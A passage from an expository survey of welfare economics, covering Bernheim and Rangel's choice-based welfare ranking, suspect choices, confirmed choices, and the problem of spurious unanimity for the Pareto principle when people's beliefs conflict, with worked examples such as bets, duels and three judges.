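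A person's choices must agree in every frame before one drug ranks above the other. If the clinic printed nine more leaflets that began with years of life, the person would choose B in ten frames and A in one, and the two drugs would still be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel give two reasons for not following the majority. An analyst can invent as many variations of a frame as she likes, so the count is arbitrary. An unusual frame may also be the one in which people understand their options best.

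In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a lecture on the same approach, Bernheim (2008) warns against taking the voters literally. The ranking depends only on what people choose, so two psychological theories that predict the same choices give the same ranking. An evaluator can therefore use the ranking without assuming the inner rational agent that critics find in preference purification.

### Why the ranking has no cycles

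Suppose three options formed a cycle, with x P* y, y P* z and z P* x. When Mira faces the menu of these three options, in any frame, she doesn't choose y, because x is available. She doesn't choose z, because y is available, and she doesn't choose x, because z is available. She therefore chooses nothing, which contradicts the assumption that she is willing to choose something in every situation. The same argument works for a cycle of any length, because each option in the cycle is ruled out by another.

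An evaluator who keeps moving to unambiguously better options can never return to one she has left, so on a finite menu she must eventually stop. Every finite menu therefore contains at least one option with no unambiguously better alternative.

The proof depends on the choice from the largest menu. In the earlier example, Mira preferred drug A to B, B to C and C to A. An evaluator who knew only these pairwise choices would find a better alternative to every drug. But Mira must also choose when all three are available. If she takes A, she has chosen it with C available, so C is no longer unambiguously better than A. A still ranks above B, and B above C, but A and C are unranked. P* therefore has no cycles but need not be transitive.

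This lets the evaluator avoid the loss without deciding which of Mira's three preferences is wrong. But the result depends heavily on her choice from the full menu. If she had taken B, the evaluator would have dropped the ranking of A over B instead. If nobody has seen her make that choice, the evaluator needs a reliable prediction of it.

Bernheim and Rangel show that no rule for turning choices into a ranking can rank more pairs than P* without overruling a choice. Suppose another rule ranks x above y where P* does not. Then Mira must have chosen y in some situation where x was available. The other rule overrules that choice, because it implies that x would have been better for her.

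### Removing suspect choices

So far, every choice has counted, but Bernheim and Rangel also let the evaluator remove suspect choices and apply the criterion to the rest, which they call the welfare-relevant domain. Removing choices can add rankings but never takes one away, because x P* y requires only that Mira never chooses y when x is available in the remaining situations. Suppose eye-tracking shows that she stopped reading the second leaflet before she reached the years of life. The evaluator can then discard the right-hand column of the table, and the choices in the left-hand column rank B above A and A above C.

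To justify discarding one of a person's choices, the evaluator needs evidence that she misperceived her options. She may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact, predicted the consequences wrongly, or learned too slowly from experience. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, a man chooses x when he hears the options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark or that he is blind, we should go by his choice of x. We don't have to judge whether x or y is better, because the evidence is about what he could take in.

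Bernheim and Rangel apply the same reasoning to addiction. They cite neuroscientific evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance makes the brain's system for learning which cues predict rewards malfunction when cues associated with the substance are present. They therefore set aside choices made around those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance. In simpler cases, a factual quiz may be enough to justify setting a choice aside. Where hard evidence is lacking, they suggest treating a choice as provisionally suspect and reporting how the conclusions change when it is excluded.

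Disagreement between a person's choices at different times is not enough to discard either one. Bernheim and Rangel would keep both Mira's Sunday choice to take Monday's pill and her Monday choice to skip it, so neither option ranks above the other.

Asking Mira which of the two choices she wants to follow would only postpone the problem, even if it seems fairer. She would have to answer before Monday evening, while the sickness is still distant, so she would probably repeat Sunday's view. Her answer would also be one more choice among the same options, and the evaluator would need a reason beyond her choices to give it priority over the others.

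For some people, nearly all choices are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel mention severe dementia and early childhood, and suggest replacing the suspect choices with those of similar people whose decision-making is unimpaired. They accept that this is paternalism. The replacement also makes the ranking depend on who counts as similar, which the person's own choices can't determine.

### Price tags with and without sales tax

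Bernheim's lecture mentions sales taxes as a practical application of the criterion. American shops usually display prices before tax and add the tax at the till. In a 2006 experiment, published in 2009, Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft tested whether this affects what people buy. For three weeks, they added tags showing the price including tax to about 750 products in a Californian grocery store, including cosmetics and deodorants. The sales tax was 7.375 per cent, and the tags did not change the prices customers paid. They compared sales of these products with sales of other products in the same store and with sales in two similar stores.

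The new tags reduced sales by about 8 per cent. Most customers knew which products were taxable when the researchers asked them, so ignorance of the tax probably doesn't explain the drop. They seem not to have considered the tax when they looked at the shelf. This kind of evidence justifies excluding choices made with the ordinary tags, because those tags show less than the customer will pay.

Suppose a customer would pay up to $10.50 for a hairbrush that costs $10 before tax and $10.74 with tax. She buys it when the tag shows $10 but not when it shows $10.74. If the evaluator keeps both choices, neither buying nor not buying ranks above the other. If the evaluator removes the choice made with the $10 tag, not buying is better, and the hairbrush costs the customer 24 cents more than it is worth to her.

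The experiment measured total sales, so it doesn't show which customers made a mistake. Some may also have taken the unfamiliar tags for a price rise. The researchers had separate evidence that the tags alone don't explain the result. Across American states, alcohol consumption fell more after increases in taxes included in the displayed price than after increases in taxes added at the till. The case for removal is unusually clear here because everyone can agree on what the hairbrush costs. Neither of Mira's leaflets misstates anything, so sales figures for A and B would not show which leaflet to disregard.

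### From choices to judgments

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim keeps the formal criterion but changes the reason for using it. He and Rangel had argued in 2008 that choices could guide a planner simply because they are choices, whatever process produced them. In the later paper, he defers to a choice because it expresses the person's judgment of what is good for her, so he lets evaluators correct people's judgments about means but not about ultimate aims.

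On the later view, the evaluator first identifies the choices that merit deference and then applies P* to them. The order was the same in 2008, but removing choices was then a way to refine a criterion that already worked without it, whereas the later view holds that a choice based on a misunderstanding never merited deference.

Bernheim illustrates the first step with Norma, who must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas and chooses it. By Bernheim's definition, her choice is a mistake only if she would take the red box after looking again. The evaluator needs to know only that she had forgotten the pears and which box she chooses once she has seen them, not that she expected bananas.

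This also limits what an evaluator can infer from regret. If Norma opens the yellow box and says only that she wishes she had taken the other one, she may have changed her mind. If she says that she had forgotten about the pears, that is evidence of a misunderstanding.

The 2016 paper also gives a larger role to data other than choices. Nobody chooses how likely an oil spill is, for example, so an economist can't observe that choice. Bernheim suggests predicting what people would choose if they could, using their reports of their well-being and even physical measurements such as skin conductance. Because this approach doesn't treat the reports as direct measures of welfare, two survey questions that give different answers can both be useful if together they improve the prediction.

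Some conflicts will remain after the first step. Bernheim thinks people form some of their preferences only when they choose. If so, Mira's two values for a drowsy hour may both be genuine judgments, and there may be no underlying preference for the evaluator to discover. Leaving A and B unranked would then describe her situation accurately.

### When frames disagree too often

Even an accurate ranking may have too many gaps to guide policy. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference?*, points out that the ranking tends to become less informative as an observer collects more choices, because a new observation can break a ranking but can't create one. If a persuasive salesman once talked Mira into taking C instead of A, the only ranking in the table would disappear, unless the evaluator could show that the salesman had misled her. Bernheim and Rangel themselves accept that choice might be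 almost useless as a guide if the data included every conceivable situation.

Bernheim replies that partial conclusions are often enough. The one about the canteen customer's cake, for example, left only prices between $2 and $3 undecided. If moving the cake changed what she would pay only from $2.40 to $2.60, the undecided range would be 20 cents wide. Bernheim and Rangel prove more generally that their ranking approaches the standard one as the effects of framing shrink.

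This is a good reply for policies that change what people get, but it doesn't help with policies that change only the frame, such as a new default or a different leaflet. Suppose Mira chooses from the same menu twice, picking drug B with the first leaflet and drug A with the second. Each drug was available when she chose the other, so neither can be unambiguously better. Bernheim acknowledges in his lecture that changing a frame, by itself, always has an ambiguous effect on welfare. A clinic can therefore determine which leaflet is better only by showing that one of them leads patients to misunderstand their options.

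A person's choices over time may not settle even obvious comparisons. Suppose that on Monday, Mira can choose between a plan that gives her 10 units of enjoyment on both Tuesday and Wednesday, and one that gives her 9 on both days. If she takes the first plan, she may exchange it on Tuesday for 16 units that day and none on Wednesday. As before, she gives future enjoyment half the weight of present enjoyment. On Tuesday, she would make the exchange, because it would be worth 16 to her and keeping the plan would be worth 10 + 5 = 15. She foresees this on Monday, when all the enjoyment is in the future, so the exchange is worth 16/2 = 8 to her and the plan with 9 on both days is worth (9 + 9)/2 = 9. She therefore chooses the plan with 9, although she could have had 10 on both days by taking the first plan and keeping it.

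Because of this one choice, 10 on both days is not unambiguously better than 9 on both days. Bernheim and Rangel respond that anyone troubled by such a result must think the choice shouldn't count, and should say so openly. They suggest excluding decisions a person makes in stages and keeping those she commits to all at once.

The suggestion is sensible, but it lacks the evidence of misperception that justified the earlier removals, because Mira understands her options perfectly and predicts her own behaviour correctly. Bernheim and Rangel defend this removal by arguing that choices made at a single time express one coherent perspective, but they admit that they have no general definition of coherence. An evaluator who removes choices for this reason is judging which of Mira's perspectives to respect.

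### When every frame contains the same error

The opposite problem arises when a person's choices agree because she makes the same mistake every time. If Mira wrongly believes that A is harmless, she may choose it over B with either leaflet, at any time of day and whichever drug is the default. A is unambiguously better according to the criterion, even though B is better by her own values. Varying the frame can reveal her mistake only if some frame corrects it.

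Bernheim's two-step method can deal with this case. Her doctor can ask her what she thinks A does to the liver. If her answer is wrong, the evaluator removes all the choices based on it and finds out or predicts what she would choose after learning the truth. Even if every observed choice is based on the error, there is still a possible situation in which she would choose without it.

Bernheim limits this reply. An economist might claim that a man who never orders salad really prefers it, but that habit always stops him. If no setting would lead the man to order salad, Bernheim rejects the claim that he would be better off with it by his own judgment. This usefully protects against evaluators who attribute their own tastes to other people. It also leaves in the ranking any error that no available information or change of setting can remove. For example, Mira's choice of A counts until somebody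 discovers that A damages the liver.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, argues that people who choose the same option whatever the default may still be harming themselves, for instance because they are too optimistic or care too little about the future. His example is a car buyer who turns down safety features, including a rear camera, that would cost her $75. If she underestimates the risk of an accident, Bernheim can treat her choice as misinformed. If she knows the risk but gives little weight to her future, it is less clear what Bernheim can do, because how much she values her future may be one of the ultimate aims to which he defers.

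Sunstein also observes that nearly all the choices that matter for regulation are choices of means to some further end. A car buyer, for example, wants a rear camera for what it will do for her, which she has to predict. The evaluator's main task is therefore the first step, deciding whether people have predicted well. Sunstein would presume in favour of informed, unbiased choices, but would let regulators override that presumption if the choices make people's lives go badly enough. Bernheim answers that an analyst who disagrees with an informed person about a good life merely has a different opinion. Bernheim's criterion gives no reason to prefer the value the doctor places on a drowsy hour to the value an informed Mira would place on it, even if the doctor is right.

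### Choices that people confirm

Ferreira proposes to fill some of the gaps by asking people about their choices. He argues that an evaluator should defer to a choice if the person reports, at the time of the evaluation, that she would want herself to repeat it. He calls these confirmed choices. In his example, Norah chooses an apple for the following week. A week later, she chooses again and takes a Snickers bar. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does not rank the two snacks. If Norah later says that she would want to choose the Snickers in both situations, Ferreira concludes that it is better for her by her own judgment at that time.

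Conflicts like Norah's are common. Ferreira takes the example from an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which people chose a snack a week ahead without knowing that they could choose again. Of those who chose a healthy snack in advance, between 62 and 82 per cent switched to an unhealthy one when the time came, depending on how hungry they were at each choice. An evaluator who did not resolve any of these reversals could say little about which snack was better for most of these people.

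Ferreira argues that respecting a person's sovereignty means respecting the choices she wants others to respect, which may not be all of them. For example, a smoker who wants to stop doesn't want a planner to treat each cigarette he smokes as his judgment of what is good for him. Ferreira also argues that confirmed choices are better evidence of which preferences people endorse, and that they capture parts of well-being such as living by one's values and avoiding regret.

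He cites a study by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues, who put hypothetical choices to 929 people, such as one between a job that allows more sleep and a job that pays more. The researchers asked people which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28 per cent of 7,302 pairs. This shows that people often distinguish between what they would do and what they would like to do, but the second answer may not be a better guide to their welfare, because they may want to choose whatever sounds more admirable.

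Bernheim would object that the request for confirmation is one more frame. If Norah answers after eating, her later point of view counts for more than her earlier one, and knowing how things turned out may affect her answer. Ferreira replies, in part, that he is looking for a fallible indicator of what is good for her at the time of the evaluation, and doesn't claim that her answer will be stable. That makes his proposal more useful for helping people now than for judging how well their whole lives go.

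False beliefs are a more serious difficulty, since a misinformed Mira would confirm her choice of A. Ferreira accepts that people's reports about their choices are reliable only if they are honest, informed, carefully considered, and robust to trivial changes in context. But requiring robustness brings back agreement across frames, now applied to what people say about their choices. The clinic could ask Mira after each leaflet whether she would want to choose the same drug again. If her answer changed with the leaflet, the clinic would still have no ranking of A and B.

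Confirmation is probably most useful for deciding whom to help. Ferreira suggests aiming nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, at those who don't confirm their own behaviour. A programme could offer reminders to smokers who say they want to stop and leave the others alone. Its designers would not have to decide whether smoking is bad for every smoker, but the programme would miss any smoker who was wrong to be content with smoking.

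## Agreement between people whose beliefs conflict

When one person's choices conflict, an evaluator can look for an option that the person prefers in every frame. With several people, the evaluator can look for an option that everyone prefers. The Pareto principle ranks that option higher whatever their reasons. But two people can prefer the same option because their beliefs conflict, in which case at least one of them is mistaken.

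Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If a gentleman thinks he will win with probability p, his expected utility from the duel is p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5, so he wants to fight if p is above five sixths. If each is 85 per cent sure that he will win, each expects a utility of 0.1 from the duel, and the Pareto principle implies that society should prefer the duel too. Yet one of them will die, and their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins. If they agreed about the odds, at least one would back down.

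### A bet that both sides expect to win

The same thing can happen with money. Suppose Ann thinks it will rain tomorrow with probability 0.9, while Bo puts the probability at 0.1. They agree that Bo will pay Ann 10 if it rains and that Ann will pay Bo 10 if it doesn't. Each also pays a fee of 1 to cover the cost of arranging the bet. If utility is simply money, Ann expects to gain

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 7,

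and Bo expects the same. Now evaluate both of them with a single probability of rain, p. Ann's expected gain is 20p − 11 and Bo's is 9 − 20p, so the total is −2 whatever p is.

The example simplifies a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, described in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014). Joe was 90 per cent sure that a pillow had a natural filling, and Bob was 90 per cent sure that it didn't. They bet $100, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to gain $35. They may have enjoyed the bet enough to justify the cost of a pillow, and a planner could ask them. But if each bet only because he expected to win, the bet moved $100 from one to the other and destroyed a good pillow.

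### Mongin's argument against the Pareto principle

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. He builds his argument around an imagined observer who ranks options for society.

1. The observer needs a reason to rank the unanimously preferred option higher.
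2. People's preferences between the two options are not in themselves such a reason.
3. The observer may draw only on people's preferences and on their reasons for them.
4. The observer's reason must therefore come from the people's own reasons.
5. When unanimity is spurious, those reasons point in opposite directions, and the observer has no principle for choosing between them.
6. The unanimous preference therefore does not oblige the observer to share it.

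Mongin concludes only that Ann and Bo's agreement doesn't settle whether the observer should support or oppose the bet. He doesn't assume that anyone is irrational.

Defenders of consumer sovereignty would reject the second premise because they think people's preferences do count in themselves. Mongin replies that people may all want a bridge without having considered how it will redirect trade. His conclusion also follows from the view that preferences are evidence about welfare. Ann's wish to bet is good evidence that the bet will benefit her only if she is a good judge of the weather, and the same is true of Bo. An evaluator who learns why they want to bet can't consistently trust both of them.

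Under the third premise, the observer cannot consult a weather forecast. An official with a reliable forecast would have reason to expect one of them to gain, but she would be relying on the forecast rather than on their agreement.

Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. In his example, a bridge will link a poor country to a rich neighbour. Everyone knows it will end the poor country's traditional way of life and make its poor people's lives more convenient. One group welcomes the end of the traditional way of life and regrets the added convenience, and the other group feels the reverse. Both support the bridge because each cares more about the effect it welcomes.

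This extension is less convincing, because both groups will get what they expect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, point out that tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that somebody is mistaken. If Ann sells Bo a coat because he likes it more than she does, their different tastes make the sale worthwhile. The bridge is a harder case only if the two groups are giving opinions about what is good for the country. Those opinions contradict each other, so an observer who combines them as judgments has to ask who is right.

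### Mongin's impossibility theorem

In 1995 Mongin proved that the Pareto principle causes problems when people's beliefs differ. Harsanyi's theorem, which derives a weighted sum of utilities, assumes everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin instead used the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, in which each person maximizes expected utility with her own probabilities.

The theorem concerns an observer who also maximizes expected utility, with one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome. If people's beliefs and tastes differ enough, in a sense that Mongin makes precise, an observer who follows every unanimous strict preference must have either the probabilities or the utilities of a single person. Mongin calls both cases dictatorship. Under the same condition, no observer can satisfy the stronger Pareto principle, which also requires the observer to prefer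 an option when some people prefer it and the rest are indifferent, and to be indifferent when everyone is.

The example of Ann and Bo shows why. By the same reasoning as in Harsanyi's theorem, an observer who follows the Pareto principle must value each option by a weighted sum of Ann's and Bo's expected utilities. Suppose both weights are 1. An extra dollar for Ann if it rains then adds 0.9 to the sum, because she gives rain a probability of 0.9, while an extra dollar for Bo if it rains adds only 0.1. The observer therefore values a dollar for Ann nine times as much as a dollar for Bo if it rains, but only one ninth as much if it stays dry. But an observer with one utility for each outcome must value the two dollars in the same ratio whatever the weather. Changing the observer's probability of rain doesn't affect that ratio, because it changes the value of both dollars by the same factor.

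In general, let the status quo have utility zero for everyone. For every outcome x and every event s that the observer thinks possible, the Pareto principle requires

P₀(s)u₀(x) = a₁P₁(s)u₁(x) + a₂P₂(s)u₂(x),

where P stands for probability, u for utility, a for a person's weight, and the subscript 0 for the observer. Dividing by P₀(s) leaves u₀(x) on the left, which doesn't depend on s. Unless the two people's utilities are proportional, a₁P₁(s)/P₀(s) and a₂P₂(s)/P₀(s) must then each be the same for every event. Since each set of probabilities adds up to one, anyone with a nonzero weight must have exactly the observer's probabilities. Two people with different beliefs therefore can't both count. The weaker Pareto principle lets the observer give one of them no weight, which makes the other a dictator, and the stronger principle forbids even that.

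Baccelli and Pivato write in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* (2020) that the theorem casts doubt on economists' routine use of the Pareto principle to evaluate institutions such as financial markets. Most writers respond by weakening the principle, because they think rationality requires maximizing expected utility. Mongin observes that they still have to show why this requirement applies to the observer, whereas the argument from spurious unanimity doesn't depend on the requirement.

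Others keep the full principle. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, report that Yves Sprumont does so, but that his social decisions then no longer maximize expected utility. For example, an observer who added up Ann's and Bo's expectations would approve of the bet because their expected gains total 14, although together they are certain to lose 2.

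### Requiring agreement about the odds

Gilboa and colleagues restrict the principle to options on which people's beliefs agree. They call an option a lottery if everyone assigns the same probability to each of its possible outcomes. Their restricted Pareto condition is:

if a and b are lotteries and every individual is indifferent between them, society is indifferent between them.

They prove that, when society also maximizes expected utility, this condition holds if and only if society's utilities and probabilities have the form

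u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ and P₀ = b₁P₁ + … + bₙPₙ,

apart from a constant in the utilities. The belief weights b₁ to bₙ add up to one, but further conditions are needed to rule out negative weights of either kind.

The result for utilities is Harsanyi's theorem applied to lotteries. The result for beliefs is more surprising, because the condition covers only indifference between options. The proof starts with an event F to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Suppose society gave F a higher probability and preferred outcome x to outcome y. One lottery gives x if F happens and y if it doesn't, and a second does the reverse. Every individual is indifferent between the two, but society would prefer the first, which violates the condition. Society must therefore also give F a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then extend this to all events by assuming that people can divide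 events as finely as they like.

The bet is not a lottery in their sense, because Ann and Bo disagree about rain, so their agreement doesn't bind society. Society still has to evaluate the bet with its own utilities and beliefs. If Ann and Bo have equal weight, the total is −2 whatever the average belief, and society rejects the bet. The same calculation gives −4 for the duel. With unequal weights, beliefs start to matter. If Ann's utility has a weight of 3 and Bo's has a weight of 1, the bet is worth

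3(20p − 11) + (9 − 20p) = 40p − 24,

which is positive if p is above 0.6. If society also gives Ann's belief three quarters of the weight, its probability of rain is 0.7 and the bet is worth 4. It would then approve of the bet as a way of moving money to Ann.

Averaging beliefs has attracted more criticism than summing utilities. Pivato and Tchouante object that it doesn't fit well with learning from evidence. Suppose society averages Ann's 0.9 probability of rain and Bo's 0.1 to get 0.5, and then sees dark clouds, which are twice as likely when rain is coming as when it isn't. Updating the average gives about 0.67. If Ann and Bo update first, they get about 0.95 and 0.18, which average about 0.56. Society's belief depends on whether it averages before or after seeing the clouds. Franz Dietrich has derived a rule that uses geometric averages instead and avoids this problem.

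Mongin objects that people can agree on a probability and still be collectively wrong. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew one too. If both answer 10 per cent, any average of their answers is also 10 per cent. But an observer who knows how the draws worked can infer that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

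The two people would reach the same conclusion if they heard each other's answers. Averaging is therefore easier to defend once people have shared what they know. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024), the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, adds that a planner who knew people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle could already infer their private information from the possibilities each person has ruled out.

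Pivato and Tchouante treat how much each person's welfare should count as an ethical question and how likely it is to rain as a question about evidence, so they see no reason for one theorem to answer both. They apply the Pareto principle only to sequences of options for which people's probabilities come closer and closer together. For instance, Ann and Bo may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but both will think its sixth decimal place is about equally likely to be odd or even. This weaker principle still yields a weighted sum of utilities and leaves society free to choose its beliefs by other means. The principle is enough to reject the bet if Ann and Bo have equal weight, but with unequal weights the planner still needs a forecast.

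### Judging by every reasonable belief

Brunnermeier and colleagues propose a criterion for a planner who is sure that some people's beliefs are distorted but can't tell whose. The planner treats every weighted average of people's beliefs as reasonable, so for the bet any probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.9 qualifies. An option y is belief-neutral inferior to x if, for every reasonable belief p,

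Eₚ[u₁(y) + … + uₙ(y)] < Eₚ[u₁(x) + … + uₙ(x)],

where Eₚ is the expected value according to p. The bet is inferior to no bet, because it lowers the total by 2 at every probability.

That version weights everyone's utility equally. A second version needs no weights and classes an option as inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. At a probability of 0.9, the bet gives Ann an expected 7 and Bo −9. Both would do better if Bo gave Ann 8 instead of betting, since she would have 8 and he would have −8. At a probability of 0.1, both would do better if Ann gave Bo 8.

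This verdict is limited because the better alternative changes with the belief. At a probability of 0.9, forbidding the bet without arranging any payment makes Ann worse off, since she loses an expected gain of 7. To call that an improvement, a planner has to weigh Ann's loss against Bo's gain, as the first version does.

The criterion leaves some options unranked. In another version of the pillow story, Bob thinks the filling is poisonous, and destroying a poisonous pillow is worth $100 to society. The total expected gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 dollars by Bob's belief and 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 dollars by Joe's. The criterion therefore can't rank betting against not betting, and the planner needs to find out what is in the pillow.

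The criterion can also expose an error that everyone makes. Brunnermeier and colleagues consider motorists who know the average risk of an accident but think that accidents happen to other people. Suppose 1,000 motorists agree that ten of them will crash. Wearing a seat belt causes each of them discomfort worth 1, and crashing without one causes extra harm worth 200. If each puts his own risk at 0.2 per cent, he expects a belt to prevent only 0.4 of harm, so nobody wears one. Their estimates of their own risks imply two crashes in total, but they all expect ten. If the planner accepts only beliefs that match the agreed total, seat belts prevent harm worth 2,000 and cause discomfort worth 1,000, whoever crashes.

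The criterion assumes that the disagreement comes from distorted beliefs. As Brunnermeier and colleagues acknowledge, people can also disagree because they held different assumptions before seeing any evidence, which some economists consider rational. The total is −2 whatever the source of the disagreement, but the case for interfering depends on that source. Two meteorologists who understand why they disagree and still want to bet have a stronger claim to be left alone than two people who have misread the forecast.

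In their 2013 paper, Gilboa and colleagues require unanimity and also that some single belief, if everyone involved held it, would lead them all to prefer the trade. Applying this test does not require deciding whose belief is distorted. Ann and Bo's bet fails because Ann would need a probability of at least 0.55 to prefer it, and Bo would need one of at most 0.45. A sale can pass if the buyer and seller trade because their tastes differ.

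Qu (2017), in *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance*, argues that this test is too lenient, because the single belief may contradict something everyone already agrees on. Suppose Ann and Bo's contract also pays each of them 5 if it snows, in which case they call off the bet but still pay the fees. Both put the chance of snow at 10 per cent. The contract passes the 2013 test because a belief that snow is 90 per cent likely would make it attractive to both. Qu requires the single belief to keep the chance of snow at 10 per cent. Their combined expected gain is then 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so at least one of them must lose on average, and the contract fails.

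### When nobody's belief can be trusted

*Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who wants decisions that hold up even if everyone's model of the world is distorted. People can take several probabilities seriously at once, and the planner applies a version of the Pareto principle that covers only outcomes on which people's tastes agree. Mudekereza finds that such a planner adopts one person's belief and never averages people's beliefs.

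One reason is that a mixture may have less evidence behind it than either of its parts. If Ann's model predicts that a storm will arrive and Bo's predicts that it will pass to the north, neither model supports a 50 per cent chance of arrival. Mudekereza also shows that the weights in an average can change with the policy being considered, so the resulting belief depends on the policy's outcomes. Averaging becomes possible again under a different Pareto condition if people's tastes differ, some of them share at least one belief, and the sets of beliefs they take seriously have a suitable form.

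This changes the verdict on the bet only if the weights are unequal. With equal weights, the total is −2 whichever belief the planner adopts. With weights of 3 for Ann and 1 for Bo, the bet is worth 12 by Ann's belief, −20 by Bo's and −4 by the simple average, so the verdict depends on whose belief the planner adopts. Where averaging is possible, Mudekereza's planner gives more weight to the beliefs of people who consider a narrower range of probabilities, out of respect for their confidence. That seems risky, since overconfidence is one of the biases that led Brunnermeier and colleagues to distrust people's beliefs.

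People who take several probabilities seriously may also decline to rank the options. Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.9, and Bo thinks it is between 0.1 and 0.6. Each person's expected result from the bet then ranges from a loss of 3 to a gain of 7, so neither can say whether betting is better. If an evaluator applied the axiom from *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* to every bet, she could not say that not betting is better either, even though the bet lowers the total by 2 whether or not it rains. The axiom therefore seems to need a restriction like the one that Gilboa and colleagues placed on the Pareto principle.

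### Three judges with different reasons

People who have nothing to gain can also agree unanimously for conflicting reasons. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, imagines three judges deciding whether a defendant must pay damages. The law requires payment only if the defendant had a duty of care, the defendant was negligent, and the negligence caused the damage.

| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
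|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second judge | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Third judge | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? |

All three judges reject the claim for damages, each because they think a different condition is unmet. But two judges accept each condition, so a court that voted on the conditions separately would award damages that none of its members supports.

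The court could avoid this by requiring more than two thirds of the judges to accept each condition. If all three conditions passed, fewer than a third of the judges would have rejected each one, so at least one judge must have accepted all three and supported the claim. But in a court of three, every condition would need a unanimous vote. Nehring shows that no such rule exists for more complicated laws. If a claim succeeds when at least two of four conditions hold, any rule that decides each condition only by the votes on that condition either makes one judge a dictator or can contradict a unanimous verdict.

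Nehring finds the same conflict with probabilities. Suppose Ann and Bo are considering an investment that repays ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. It is worth making if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Ann gives the first event a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and Bo does the reverse. Each puts the chance of success at 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 per cent and would decline. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent and should invest.

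The averaging rule of Gilboa and colleagues preserves Ann and Bo's agreement that there is a 9 per cent chance of both events happening, because the average of their two estimates is also 9 per cent. But the rule gives each event a probability of 50 per cent, and if the events were independent, both would happen 25 per cent of the time. The events are therefore related under the averaged belief, although Ann and Bo both think they are independent.

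Nehring thinks that whether to follow the unanimous verdict depends on whose interests are at stake. If Ann and Bo are investing their own money, he thinks they should decline, because reasonable people can start from different assumptions and have a right to make mistakes in their own affairs. If they are trustees investing for a child, their preferences matter only as information. The judges are in the same position, since the damages are not theirs. This matches the distinction between combining interests and combining judgments.

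The right to make mistakes also protects Ann and Bo's original bet, whether or not it is good for them. Nehring acknowledges that his position has an odd consequence for the trustees. A single trustee who puts the chance of success at 9 per cent should decline to invest, but two trustees who both give that figure may have to invest.

This may be right if the trustees' estimates for each event are the better evidence, but other ways of combining those estimates give figures other than 25 per cent. If each trustee is an expert on the event she thinks likely, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent. If each is an expert on the event she thinks unlikely, it is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent. The trustees therefore need to know which of them is reliable about each event before they set aside their shared conclusion.

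### Can preferences reveal the conflict?

Mongin concluded that an observer has to know people's reasons as well as their preferences. *Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) argues that preferences may be enough if the observer looks at more of them. It argues that rational collective decisions under uncertainty require abandoning Arrow's condition that society rank each pair of options solely by how individuals rank that pair.

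Another pair, Cy and Dee, both think rain has a probability of one half. Each needs $9 for the last bus home, so gaining $9 is worth 30 to each of them, while losing $11 is worth −11. Each therefore expects 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 11 = 9.5 from the bet. Both pairs prefer betting to not betting, so a rule that uses only their preferences between those two options must treat the pairs alike, even though Cy and Dee's expected gains rest on a shared belief and Ann and Bo's do not.

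Their preferences about other bets reveal the difference. Cy would happily bet on dry weather instead, but Ann wouldn't. Ann would pay up to $9 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and Bo would pay only $1, which implies that they put the probability of rain at 0.9 and 0.1. An observer could then apply the belief-neutral criterion without asking anyone for reasons. The reply therefore refutes the claim that preferences can never be enough, but it requires far more information than a vote on the bet.

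But this inference assumes that a dollar is worth as much to Ann in the rain as in dry weather. Suppose instead that Ann sells ice cream, Bo sells umbrellas, and both put the probability of rain at one half. Ann earns little when it rains, so a dollar is worth 9 to her then and 1 when it is dry. The reverse is true for Bo. Ann would still pay $9 for the ticket, because half of 9 is nine times half of 1, and she would make the same choices about every bet on rain as before. This time the bet insures each of them against a day of poor sales, and both expect to gain 0.5 × 9 × 9 − 0.5 × 11 × 1 = 35.

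Pivato and Tchouante note that it is generally difficult to infer beliefs from preferences. Even a complete record of Ann's and Bo's bets on rain would not show whether they disagree about the weather or are insuring each other. To find out, an observer could ask them how likely they think rain is, which is a question about their reasons for betting.

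## Letting people correct one another's preferences

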